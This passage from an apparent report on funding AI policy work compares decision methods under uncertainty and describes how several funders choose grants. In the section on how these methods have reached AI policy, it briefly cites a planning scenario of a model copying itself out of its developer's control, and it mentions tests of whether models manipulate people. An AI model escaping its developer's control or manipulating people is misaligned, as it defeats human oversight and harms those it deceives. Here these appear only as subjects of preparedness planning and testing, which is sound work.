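If there is also a 60% chance that another group will publish an equally good study before the ministry decides, the funder's own study can make a difference in only the remaining 40% of cases. Assuming the three probabilities are independent, multiplying $960,000 by this 40%, a one-in-four chance of a response, and a 50% chance that the window is still open gives $48,000.

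Information can do harm when other people use it. A funder can ignore an unhelpful finding but cannot stop others from acting on it. For example, a published test showing which models give useful advice on making a pathogen helps a regulator decide what to restrict, but it also helps an attacker choose a model.

More users can also raise the value of a study. If ten ministries faced the same choice about incident reporting, and each responded as weakly as the American cities, a study worth $48,000 to one of them would be worth $480,000 to all ten. This favours questions that many governments share, such as whether companies report honestly when each report can lead to a fine. But at the Scottish water centre, narrow requests from a single agency were the most likely to have an effect. A funder choosing between a general study and a narrow one therefore has to judge whether the extra users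 would make up for the weaker response from each.

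## Choosing when probabilities cannot be agreed

Every value-of-information calculation starts from the funder's existing probabilities. Members of a funding committee may hold different probabilities, or may disagree about how AI policy works. One member might think governments will regulate AI as soon as the public worries enough, while another thinks they will act only when a disaster forces them to. The committee has to spend its money before anyone can show who is right.

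Suppose the committee has $1 million and three hypothetical proposals. One group would draft an incident-reporting law, a second would write testing standards that AI companies could adopt voluntarily, and a third would train technical advisers. The value of each grant depends on whether AI progress is fast or slow and on whether the government is active or passive. The table gives the units of good each grant would do in each combination.

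| Grant | Fast, active | Fast, passive | Slow, active | Slow, passive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft law | 70 | −40 | 130 | 0 | 40 |
| Company standards | 10 | 70 | 50 | 10 | 35 |
| Training | 30 | 25 | 40 | 25 | 30 |

The draft law does the most good when an active government has time to get it right. When progress is fast and the government is passive, legislators pass a weak version that overrides stricter local rules, and the grant does harm. Company standards matter most in that future, because nobody else is setting rules. Trained advisers are somewhat useful in every future.

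The last column gives each future a 25% chance. A funder who maximises expected value would choose the draft law, with 40 units.

### What the average hides

Nobody on the committee believes those 25% figures. They all put the chance of fast progress at 50%, but one member thinks there is a 70% chance that the government will be active, and another says 20%. On the 70% estimate, the draft law is worth 64 units and the company standards 33. On the 20% estimate, the draft law is worth 4 and the standards 38. The two members therefore disagree about which grant is best, which the single figure of 40 does not show.

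Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, identify the main worry behind methods for deep uncertainty as the risk that the best option under one person's best-guess probabilities may be poor, or even catastrophic, under others that the evidence does not rule out. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes two ways that planning from a forecast can fail. Either people cannot agree on the assumptions and nothing happens, or they agree too readily and the plan fails when the forecast turns out wrong.

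The cheapest remedy is a *sensitivity range*, which shows how the answer changes as one input varies. If *p* is the chance of an active government, and fast and slow progress are equally likely, the averages are:

- Draft law: 120*p* − 20
- Company standards: 40 − 10*p*
- Training: 25 + 10*p*

The draft law is a better choice than the standards when *p* is above about 46%, so the committee only has to agree on whether *p* is above that threshold. If its members' estimates ran from 55% to 80%, they could fund the draft without narrowing them. Their estimates run from 20% to 70%, so they still have to settle which side of 46% *p* is on.

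Changing one input at a time can also mislead. If the chance of fast progress is 80% instead of 50%, the draft law needs a *p* of about 58% to beat the standards. A committee that had agreed on a *p* of 55% would now choose the standards instead of the draft law.

### Minimax regret

The *regret* of an option in a given future is how much worse it does there than the best available option would have done. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which requires no probabilities.

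| Grant | Fast, active | Fast, passive | Slow, active | Slow, passive | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft law | 0 | 110 | 0 | 25 | 110 |
| Company standards | 60 | 0 | 80 | 15 | 80 |
| Training | 40 | 45 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The company standards have the smallest maximum regret, at 80 units. This regret occurs if progress is slow and the government is active. In that case, the standards do 50 units of good, while the draft law would have done 130.

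Because the rule ignores probabilities, a future that everyone gives a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as much as one that everyone expects. The choice can also depend on an option that nobody takes. Suppose a fourth group offers to write an emergency plan that would do 110 units of good if progress is fast and the government active, and nothing otherwise. The largest regret of the standards rises to 100, because they do only 10 units of good in that future. The largest regret of training stays at 90, so the committee switches from standards to training, even though it rejects the emergency plan, whose own largest regret is 130.

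### Sets of probabilities

A committee that cannot agree on one probability can, rather than use none, keep every probability it thinks the evidence permits, which here is every *p* from 20% to 70%. Over this range, the draft law is worth between 4 and 64 units, the standards between 33 and 38, and training between 27 and 32.

The committee still needs a rule for choosing. A cautious rule picks the option with the highest minimum expected value, which is the standards, at 33. Mogensen and Thorstad object that this rule depends only on the most pessimistic probability and ignores the moderate ones. A more permissive rule, *maximality*, rejects an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the set. It eliminates training, because the standards do better across the whole range, but allows both the draft law and the standards, because each is better than the other on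 part of the range.

Maximality therefore rules out only one of the committee's options. That accurately reflects what the members agree on, but they still have to pick a grant.

### Robust decision making

Analysts at RAND developed *robust decision making* around 2000. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes it as running the usual analysis backward. The analyst starts with a plan, runs a computer model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and looks for conditions in which the plan does badly. Decision-makers then revise the plan and test it again.

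An early study by Robalino and Lempert, which Mogensen and Thorstad use as their example, compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. Robalino and Lempert modeled many different energy users whose choices affect the economy and one another. They selected 1,611 sets of plausible assumptions and calculated each policy's regret. The combination could beat the tax alone if users had different preferences and either the technology became cheaper at scale or users learned about it by trying it. Policymakers could debate those conditions without first agreeing on a forecast.

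Analysts using the method usually look for a *robust* option, one that does acceptably well across many futures, instead of the best option in one. The committee could call a grant acceptable if it does at least 20 units of good, which is what $1 million would buy elsewhere at a funding bar of $50,000 per unit. The draft law and the standards each meet that threshold in two of the four futures, and training meets it in all four. The committee would therefore choose the draft law if it went by the highest average, the standards if it used minimax regret, and training if it looked for robustness.

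The verdict on training depends on the definition of "acceptable". With a bar of 35 units, training passes in one future and the other two grants pass in two each. RAND's analysts often define robustness by small regret instead. If "small" means 50 units or less, training and the draft law tie at three futures each. Mogensen and Thorstad's worry about settling for what is good enough also applies to training. It clears the bar of 20 in every future, but the standards have a higher expected value on every probability that the committee takes seriously.

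Revising the option is more useful than scoring it. The draft law falls short in both passive futures, so the committee could redesign the grant. It could pay the drafting and training groups a little to get ready, then wait to see whether the government announces a bill. The rest of the money would go to the drafters if there is a bill and to the trainers if there is not. Suppose the delay reduces the good that either full grant would have done by a fifth.

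| Staged grant | Fast, active | Fast, passive | Slow, active | Slow, passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of good | 56 | 20 | 104 | 20 |
| Regret | 14 | 50 | 26 | 5 |

The staged grant does 50 units of good on average and at least 20 in every future, and its largest regret is 50. It does at least as well as each of the original grants on all three tests. Using company standards as the fallback would raise the average to 56, but the staged grant would then do only 8 units of good under slow progress and a passive government.

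### How far these methods have reached AI policy

RAND lists water resources, energy and coastal resilience among the areas where it uses robust decision making, and *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes applications to water planning and climate policy. A water agency usually has a model of its rivers and reservoirs that analysts can run thousands of times, but nobody has a comparable model of how a think tank's report changes a law.

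Robert Lempert, one of the method's developers, restated the case for this family of methods in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (April 2025). He argues that experts who present predictions in a fast-changing world can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. He recommends using several models instead of one, planning to learn along the way, and working out robust solutions with the people affected. His subject, how experts should advise society through rapid change, is much broader than choosing among research grants.

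Work on AI has mostly used the method's ideas without running its simulations. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. One example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further. Each plan would state what triggers action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it has set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

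Mengesha also argues that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk, but that additional effort may now be most valuable in preparing a coordinated response, because some failures will happen anyway. The argument draws on comparisons with nuclear safety, pandemic planning and critical infrastructure. A funder would still have to estimate how much a registry would help and whether companies would file honest plans.

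*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends rules that governments can introduce early, scale up and adjust quickly. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, published by RAND, reports on a workshop that combined historical cases with *backcasting*, in which participants start from a future they want and work backward to the steps that would lead there. These efforts help people design policy or generate options, but they do not rank grants.

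No funder is publicly known to have chosen an AI policy grant by minimax regret, sets of probabilities or robust decision making. Coefficient Giving comes closest, saying it backs work that seems good across many possible futures, but its public statements describe no scenario runs or regret tables.

One reason for the gap may be that AI policy is uncertain in ways that the committee's table leaves out. Nordström (2021) argues in *AI under great uncertainty* that policymakers may not know which outcomes are possible, which options they have, or where the problem begins and ends. The committee assumed that its list of four futures and three grants was complete. If the future that occurs is missing from the table, a choice that is robust across the four listed may still fail.

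### For and against writing down a probability

The best argument for explicit probabilities is that a committee's choice implies them even if it refuses to state them. If it funds the company standards because they have the higher expected value, it is acting as if the chance of an active government were below 46%. A member who disagrees with that figure can challenge it if it is written down. Otherwise, the most confident speaker may determine the decision.

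Writing down probabilities also lets people learn from the outcome. In three years the committee will know whether the government introduced a bill and can check whose estimate was closer, but it can't score a member who said only that the matter was deeply uncertain. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, accepts that the evidence on climate change does not determine the probabilities, but still advises policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values".

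However, a precise number can disguise an arbitrary choice. The midpoint of the committee's range is 45%, which favours the standards by 35.5 units to 34. Rounding it to 50% favours the draft law by 40 to 35. The members' disagreement over two grants has become a disagreement over whether to use 45% or 50%, which looks like a technical matter. A member who wants the draft law only needs to argue for five more percentage points.

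Robust methods have a version of the same problem. To say that a grant does well in "most" futures, the committee has to count futures, and counting them equally is much like calling them equally likely. If the committee split "fast, passive" into two futures, one with a recession and one without, company standards would pass the test in three futures out of five instead of two out of four, although nothing about the world had changed.

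Mogensen and Thorstad raise a related difficulty for sets of probabilities. If the committee weights every value of *p* from 20% to 70% equally, the average is 45%, which gives it a single probability. One possible reply is that the set as a whole represents an imprecise opinion, rather than rival guesses at one true probability. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that this will persuade everyone. They also find it harder to defend robustness across futures this way, because exactly one future will happen.

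They add that the methods are too new to have a track record on policies with long-run effects. The numbers in the payoff table are guesses too, so a committee that drops its probabilities removes only some of the guesswork. It would do better to write down each member's probability, calculate the probability at which the choice changes, and spend its time on disagreements where members fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

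### Cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks whether people can ever say anything useful about which action is better. She begins with a case where she considers uncertainty about the consequences harmless. Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom and which children are born, and one of those children might become a dictator. But not helping her is just as likely to have this effect, so the risk of a dictator gives no reason not to help her.

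*Complex cluelessness* arises when there are some reasons to think that one action would have much better long-run effects, different reasons to think that the alternative would, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad. The arguments on each side are different, so we can't simply assume that they cancel out. The dispute over whether slower AI progress would be safer has the same structure.

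Greaves suggests that people in this position might hold a set of probabilities, some favouring one action and some the other. In the report's opening section, two specialists gave a reporting rule the same 40% chance of doing 100 units of good, but one put the chance of equal harm at 10% and the other at 40%. If a third puts it at 50%, the expected benefit of the rule ranges from +30 units to −10. Maximality allows both funding the rule and declining to fund it, because neither is better under every probability in the set. If a better draft adds 5 units, the range becomes +35 to −5, which still includes zero, so both choices remain allowed.

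Greaves herself accepts that the sceptic may be right to reply that each person should settle on a probability as best they can and choose the action with the higher expected value. On this view, people may reach different answers, but consequences can still guide their choices, and their discomfort has no rational basis. A commenter on the forum page *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, which discusses a stronger version of the cluelessness argument, adds that the argument would also apply to personal decisions, yet he does not intend to walk blindly into the road outside his hotel.

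The comparison with the road is weaker than it looks, because stepping into traffic is dangerous under every plausible probability. In AI policy, informed people's probabilities differ enough that they disagree even about whether a grant would do good or harm. A funder who follows the sceptic's advice will reach a decision, but should expect it to depend heavily on who makes it. That is a reason to prefer grants that informed people agree would be beneficial, when they are nearly as good as the disputed ones. In the committee's table, the company standards and the training do no harm in any of the four futures.

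### What follows for research funding

A funder can give extra weight to grants that leave later choices open. Mogensen and Thorstad cite an early measure of this, the definition of robustness by Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta. It divides the number of acceptable long-run plans still possible after a first decision by the number possible before it. For example, a funder might have five acceptable plans for AI policy. If hiring general policy researchers leaves four of them possible, it scores 0.8. If building an institute around one bill leaves two, it scores 0.4. The measure treats all five plans as equally good and equally likely to be needed, so it works best as a tie-breaker.

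The staged grant keeps options open, but it does better on average than funding the draft law outright only if the government's announcement is accurate more than about 77% of the time. The staged grant averages 50 units if the announcement always predicts what the government will do. If the announcement is misleading in a quarter of cases, whatever the future, the average falls to 39, slightly less than funding the draft law outright.

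Funders can also split their money between projects. If the committee gives half its money to the draft law and half to the standards, and half the money does half the good, the average is 37.5 units and the largest regret is 55. That average is 2.5 units lower than for the draft law alone, but the largest regret is halved. If each group's first half-million has 70% of the effect of the full million, whether good or bad, the mixture averages 52.5 units, more than either grant alone. Splitting the money is a mistake, however, if half the budget would produce only an unfinished draft that nobody can use.

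*Worldview diversification* applies the idea to whole sets of beliefs and values. Open Philanthropy adopted a policy of this name, under which it gave substantial money to each worldview it found highly plausible. Without such a policy, the worldview on which the stakes are highest tends to get the whole budget. Suppose a funder gives a 10% chance to a worldview on which a grant to prevent catastrophe does 10,000 units of good, and a 90% chance to one on which a grant to protect workers does 100. If each grant does nothing under the other worldview, their expected values are 1,000 and 90, so the catastrophe grant wins even though the funder thinks the worldview behind it is probably wrong. Diversification avoids betting the whole budget on one estimate of the stakes, but the funder must choose each worldview's share by judgment. It also works badly when worldviews disagree about whether a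 goal is good or bad. If a funder pays one group to speed up AI and another to slow it down, their efforts may cancel out.

Lastly, a funder can pay for research that helps distinguish between the possible futures. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, suggest that policymakers treat disagreement among experts as a prompt to produce evidence faster. The committee's example shows which disagreement to start with. The table gives the committee's gain, in units of good, from learning the answer to one question before choosing among its original three grants.

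| Chance of an active government | Learning whether the government will be active | Learning whether progress will be fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 5 |
| 50% | 30 | 12.5 |
| 70% | 18 | 0 |

Real studies would provide less value, but the question about governments is still worth more at all three probabilities. The two members can therefore agree on the best research even though they disagree about the best grant. A funder in this position would gain more from studying what makes governments act than from another forecast of AI progress.

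Research can settle the committee's choice without producing agreement on a probability. If a study narrowed the members' range of estimates from 20–70% to 50–70%, they would still disagree by 20 points, but all of them would choose the draft law. If it narrowed the range to 30–60%, the choice would still be open, because the 46% threshold lies inside that range.

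## How funders compare grants in practice

The committee with $1 million to spend had a table showing how much good each grant would do in each future. Funders of AI policy work rarely publish a table like that. They read applications, judge or score each one, and fund those above a cutoff. Only some of their procedures show what one more dollar would buy.

### Judgment against published criteria

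Coefficient Giving ran its call for AI governance proposals in stages. An applicant spent about an hour on an expression of interest. If staff liked it, the applicant wrote a full proposal, which took two to six hours, and a grant investigator could then work through the plan and the budget with the applicant. The call listed six criteria:

- Theory of change: could the project plausibly make an AI catastrophe less likely or less severe?
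- Track record: has the applicant run similar projects well?
- Strategic judgment: does the applicant make good decisions under uncertainty?
- Project risks: has the applicant identified the main ways the project could fail or do harm?
- Cost-effectiveness: is the budget reasonable for the planned work, counting the time it takes from other people?
- Scale: would a first grant of about $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years, suit the project?

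Coefficient Giving's staff concentrated on the first three criteria at the first stage, and weighed all six "holistically" without publishing weights. For cost-effectiveness, they compared a project's budget with its list of activities, so a well-run project could pass even if its report would be the twentieth on the subject and change nothing. The funding bar is how the process accounts for marginal value, because Coefficient Giving meant to fund every application above the bar, however many there were, but it did not say where the bar was.

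The call also usefully suggested testing research by asking whether any of the most plausible findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. This applies the idea of value of information without calculating it. Open Philanthropy's *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant*, an older list, also covers how a grant fits with other people's work, and the staff's reservations and predictions.

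Coefficient Giving has since closed the call so staff could spend more time looking for gaps themselves. They may find better grants that way, but outsiders have even less chance of seeing which alternatives they passed over.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, explains its grants in terms of the gaps they address. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five of its grants, totaling about $1.16 million.

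| Recipient | Grant | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether models manipulate people, for the EU's AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 AI and biosecurity organisations |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | Measures of manipulation, also for the AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions |
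| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard that makes test results comparable |

Much of Founders Pledge's reasoning is about timing. The AI Office needed tests before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, and Founders Pledge expects defending the British institutions to cost far less than rebuilding them. These are arguments about marginal value, but it doesn't estimate how much each grant changes the odds of success or describe the proposals it turned down. Its best evidence for FAR.AI is a real outcome, but of past work. Google built its own manipulation tests after a FAR.AI study found a weakness in its Gemini model.

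### Numerical predictions

Longview Philanthropy gives donors a written report on each grant it recommends. The report includes the strongest case against the grant, numerical predictions of the main outcomes, and a plan for monitoring progress.

Donors can check Longview's predictions later, but to calculate a grant's marginal value they need two predictions, one with the grant and one without it. Suppose a report predicts a 60% chance that a bill will contain an incident-reporting clause if a $500,000 grant goes ahead. If the chance without the grant is 55%, the grant adds five percentage points at $100,000 each. If the chance without it is 20%, the grant adds 40 points at $12,500 each.

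In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anybody does for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health, where it publishes estimates of what it costs various charities to save a life. A member of Longview's staff replied that Longview does use cost-effectiveness estimates and looks for the best opportunities for the marginal donor. The other respondents agreed that nobody does what GiveWell does. Claire Zabel, who worked at GiveWell before joining Open Philanthropy, pointed out that estimates for AI go out of date quickly. For example, a group that works with one political party can lose most of its expected value in an election. A member of Manifund's staff added that the large funders gain little by publishing their analyses and risk criticism. Some marginal estimates probably exist in private, but outsiders can't test them.

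### A moving threshold

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, explained its scoring in August 2023. One fund manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Others may add their own scores, and the fund pays if the average is above a threshold. By then the fund had raised the threshold from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9, because donations had fallen and applications had improved.

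Staff then ranked six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list various budgets would reach. For each budget, they published fictional grants made by combining real applications. The table shows some of the grants most related to policy.

| Budget for six months | Threshold | A grant that becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $50,000 for a consultant to advise a US think tank on a new division for existential risk |
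| $5 million | 2.5 | $2,500 for two weeks' work on a paper about antitrust law and AI safety |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $58,000 for a communications firm to train staff of organisations concerned with the long-term future |
| $10 million | Lower than ever before | $75,000 for a master's degree in conflict and security, with a focus on AI |

Once the fund has $5 million, a donor who gives because of the think-tank consultant is paying for something like the communications training. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, from the Long-Term Future Fund, later listed grants the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected. Such a list is the most direct way to tell donors what their money would buy.

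Funders' ranked lists show which grant comes next but not how much good it does. Managers mostly use the scores to decide whether a grant meets the threshold, so they score grants that are clearly above or below it less carefully. A grant scored at 4 doesn't necessarily do twice as much good as one scored at 2.

### Drawing the curves

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its evaluators for marginal value directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports how 12 evaluators, called recommenders, helped to allocate $34.33 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype:

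1. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how valuable each further dollar would be.
2. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and adjust their curves.
3. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he wants to entrust to each.
4. Software simulates the resulting grants, and Tallinn can make final changes.

According to a recommender in an earlier, smaller round, the software allocated each recommender's share $1,000 at a time, always to the applicant with the highest value at that point on the recommender's curve.

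Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar to think tank A is worth 10 units and that the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000. For think tank B, it falls from 6 units to zero at $600,000. If the recommender has $300,000 to spend, the software gives A $200,000 and B $100,000, because the next dollar is then worth 5 units at either. If the recommender gets another $140,000, B receives $100,000 of it and A receives $40,000, even though A got the larger grant the first time.

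The same thing happened with real applicants when the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated a budget $5 million or $15 million larger, as described in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

| Organisation | Recommended in 2025 | Share of an extra $5 million | Share of an extra $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (scenarios of AI progress) | $2,035,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |
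| RAND's technology and security centre | $1,022,000 | $110,000 | $360,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund (lobbying) | $772,000 | $90,000 | $840,000 |
| GovAI | $756,000 | $110,000 | $290,000 |
| METR (tests of what AI models can do) | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |

The AI Futures Project received nearly four times as much as METR but would have received less than a tenth of METR's share of the next $5 million. No other funder described here has published such a group-by-group estimate. The figures for $15 million are less reliable because Tallinn had not drawn his curves that far and the fund extrapolated them.

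The curves record recommenders' opinions, and one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a project funded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1.6 million, 97% of it from the three recommenders in a group concerned with freedom. Relying on one enthusiast lets the fund support work that most people misjudge, but it also favours projects that one recommender overrates. If six people estimate the value of a useless project and each makes a random error, the highest estimate will usually be well above zero.

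Applicants can also influence the curves by asking for more. In the earlier round, the software by default drew a straight line from the value of the first dollar down to zero at the last useful one. If a group could use only $200,000 but persuaded a recommender that it could use $400,000, its 200,000th dollar would appear to be worth half as much as its first, when it was actually worth about nothing.

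### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, built a common unit in 2023 for comparing programmes that bring people into AI safety research. A *quality-adjusted research year* (QARY) is a year of work by a research scientist of a standard ability on adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. Other people's work converts into this unit as

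QARYs = years × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance.

Each weight is a rate of exchange. If ten hours of a student's work are worth one hour of a scientist's, for example, the student's scientist-equivalence is 0.1. Research in later years counts for less, by 20% a year. The cost-effectiveness of a programme is

(expected QARYs with the programme − expected QARYs without it) ÷ cost in millions of dollars.

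The Center for AI Safety estimated that a $110,000 safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, added 360 QARYs, or about 3,300 per million dollars. It estimated that the same workshop with $75,000 less in prize money would have added 250 QARYs for $35,000, or about 7,000 per million. The last $75,000 therefore added an estimated 110 QARYs, or only about 1,500 per million. The average of 3,300 would mislead a funder thinking of raising the prizes.

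The 20% annual discount also affects the comparisons a great deal. It makes one research year today worth about six in eight years' time, when today's undergraduates may be finishing their doctorates. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year because it can use better models, a year today is worth 0.23 of a year then. The two views differ by a factor of about 26, enough to reverse the choice between training students and training professionals.

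QARYs are a poor measure of policy work. As the Center for AI Safety acknowledges, they give no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. In the incident-reporting case, they would fully count a scientist's year spent on a paper that no official reads and count a year spent persuading the minister as zero. Adding up research years also ignores deadlines, even though ten more years of work on a bill are worth very little once it has passed. And the formula treats every added year as a benefit, although a policy proposal can do harm.

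The Center for AI Safety suggests fixing an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods. Scott Alexander tried something similar in his grantmaking survey, and readers disputed his figure for American AI policy.

### The Center for AI Policy

Some advocates believe that AI safety funders undervalue political work in much the same way. Their main example is the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that wanted Congress to license the most advanced AI systems. In about two years, its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. The center ran out of money and stopped work in 2025.

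Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, counted about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. A former colleague put the ratio closer to five to one. Green-Lowe thought the ratio was backwards. In his view, the field already had a dozen good ideas, but nobody was turning them into legislative text or pressing Congress to pass them.

The funders gave several reasons for refusing the group. Open Philanthropy wrote that the group's counterfactual impact did not meet the "especially high bar" for organisations that lobby, because they are politically sensitive and have less favourable tax treatment. It praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill, and said several other advocacy groups were doing great work. Longview said it knew of more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. A manager at the Long-Term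 Future Fund worried that the group conflated the risk of unreliable AI with the risk of extinction, and might give up clarity for influence. Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the group earlier, preferred other American policy organisations.

These reasons are mostly comparisons with other advocates, so the closure is weak evidence that funders reject advocacy altogether. The former colleague, who still wants more advocacy, said the group had hired too fast and lacked technical expertise, and that two founding members had left early. He also said nobody really knows how much impact it had. Green-Lowe blamed the funders' informal methods and argued for written scoring rubrics. He may be biased because his organisation had lost its funding, but the letters he published contain no scores or benchmarks, which is consistent with his account.

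### Another researcher or another advocate

A ratio of three to one does not show by itself which kind of work deserves the next dollar. Suppose good policy needs both kinds, with diminishing returns to each, so that its value is proportional to

*R*^*a* × *A*^*b*,

where *R* is the number of researchers, *A* is the number of advocates, and *a* and *b* measure how much each kind of work matters. The next advocate is then worth (*b* ÷ *a*) × (*R* ÷ *A*) times as much as the next researcher. At three researchers per advocate, the next advocate is worth three times as much if *a* and *b* are equal, but only the same if research matters three times as much. The count supports Green-Lowe's conclusion only when combined with a view about *a* and *b*.

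The model also assumes that new advocates are as good as the existing ones and never do harm. Research that fails usually changes nothing, but a clumsy campaign can make AI safety look like one party's cause or help pass a flawed rule that is hard to repeal. Once a funder accounts for sign uncertainty, these failures reduce a grant's expected value much more than wasted papers do.

It may also be unclear what to advocate. Suppose a campaign raises the chance that a rule passes by ten percentage points. The rule will do 100 units of good if it is well designed and 100 units of harm if it is not, and *s* is the chance that it is well designed. The campaign is worth

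0.1 × [100*s* − 100(1 − *s*)] = 20*s* − 10 units.

The campaign is worth nothing if *s* is 50%, 2 units if it is 60%, and 6 units if it is 80%. Research that improved the rule from 60% to 80% would therefore triple the value of the same lobbying, while going from 80% to 85% would add only one unit. Green-Lowe's argument fits the case where *s* is already high because good proposals exist. Muehlhauser's doubts about his own list of favoured policies fit the case where *s* is still low. The two sides could narrow their disagreement by estimating *s* for particular proposals, such as incident reporting.

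In this example, research alone achieves nothing, because a better rule does no good if it never passes. Advocates also argue that AI will become a partisan issue whether or not safety groups speak up, since companies are already lobbying. If they are right, staying out of politics avoids less harm than it seems to.

### Tax-deductible and political money

In 2026 some of the argument shifted to American tax law. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity from their taxable income, but the charity can do only limited lobbying and cannot take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but gifts to it are not deductible. Private foundations and many workplace giving schemes avoid 501(c)(4) organisations or cannot support them.

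An essay that year argued that donors should switch from the charities to the lobbying groups. A donor who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a charity can deduct everything above 0.5% of income, or $975,000. At the maximum rate of 35%, that saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. Giving $658,750 to a lobbying group would cost the donor the same amount, so the lobbying group is the better choice if each dollar does at least 1.52 times as much good there (1,000,000 ÷ 658,750). For someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000, none of the gift exceeds the 0.5% floor, so the two options cost the same. State taxes and gifts of shares change these figures.

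By searching for the word "policy", the essay's author found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025. A reader named five more, including grants to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. All of these went to charities. The author found only one notable grant to a lobbying group, $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024. Another reader objected that tax status is a poor guide to what a group does, and said that several charities that do advocacy, such as PauseAI US, are also short of money.

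Large donors affect what a smaller donor's money achieves. Suppose a research charity needs $2 million and Coefficient Giving will pay whatever other donors do not. A private gift of $100,000 then leaves the charity's budget unchanged and frees $100,000 for Coefficient Giving's own marginal grant. If a lobbying group has no such backer, the same gift pays for more lobbying. Coefficient Giving's budget has grown so much that charities are more likely to have this kind of backing than they were a few years ago.

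Donors also have to consider when to give. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues for giving now, before an expected wave of new money. It points out that Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended programmes from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects other funders to give more later. Small donors are losing one source of advice because Longview is closing its *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which had more than 2,000 donors. Longview's private *Frontier AI Fund* is aimed at people giving over $100,000 and supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, including advocacy groups.

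Political spending has grown on both sides of the AI policy debate. OpenAI spent $2.99 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $260,000 in 2023. Together, 11 large technology companies spent more than $105 million on all issues, not only AI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded heavily by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had $125 million for elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which lobbies for safety laws.

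Being outspent does not by itself make a side's next dollar more valuable. In the simplest model of a political contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the money. If industry has $125 million and safety groups have $20 million, another $1 million raises the safety side's chance by about 0.6 percentage points. The safety side's first million would have added about 0.8 points. If industry doubled its spending to $250 million, the next million for safety would add only 0.3 points. The best argument for giving to the safety side is therefore that it has spent little so far and that much depends on the result. Money is a crude measure of influence, though, because legislators also respond to voters and trusted advisers.

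One adviser to political donors has estimated that gifts to candidates and campaign committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best lobbying groups, according to an essay whose author did not check the figure. The ratio may also depend heavily on timing. After the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, campaigns will mostly have to wait until the next cycle to use a gift, while a lobbying group can use one when the new Congress meets in January.

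## How evaluation rewards visible output, and ways to prevent it

A lobbying group that asks donors for money has to show them what it did in the past year. It can count its meetings, its press mentions and the bills it supported, but not the accidents it prevented. Funders therefore rely on *proxy measures*, countable things that stand in for what they care about. Once grantees know that the next grant depends on the count, they have a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest.

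### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy, observing that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. *Goodhart's law* now usually refers to the shorter claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell added that the pressure damages the activity being measured. In one of his examples, staff at an employment office rushed through interviews when the office judged them by the number of cases they handled. When it judged them by the number of people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. An AI policy fellowship that reports how many fellows get policy jobs has a similar incentive to admit people who would get such jobs anyway.

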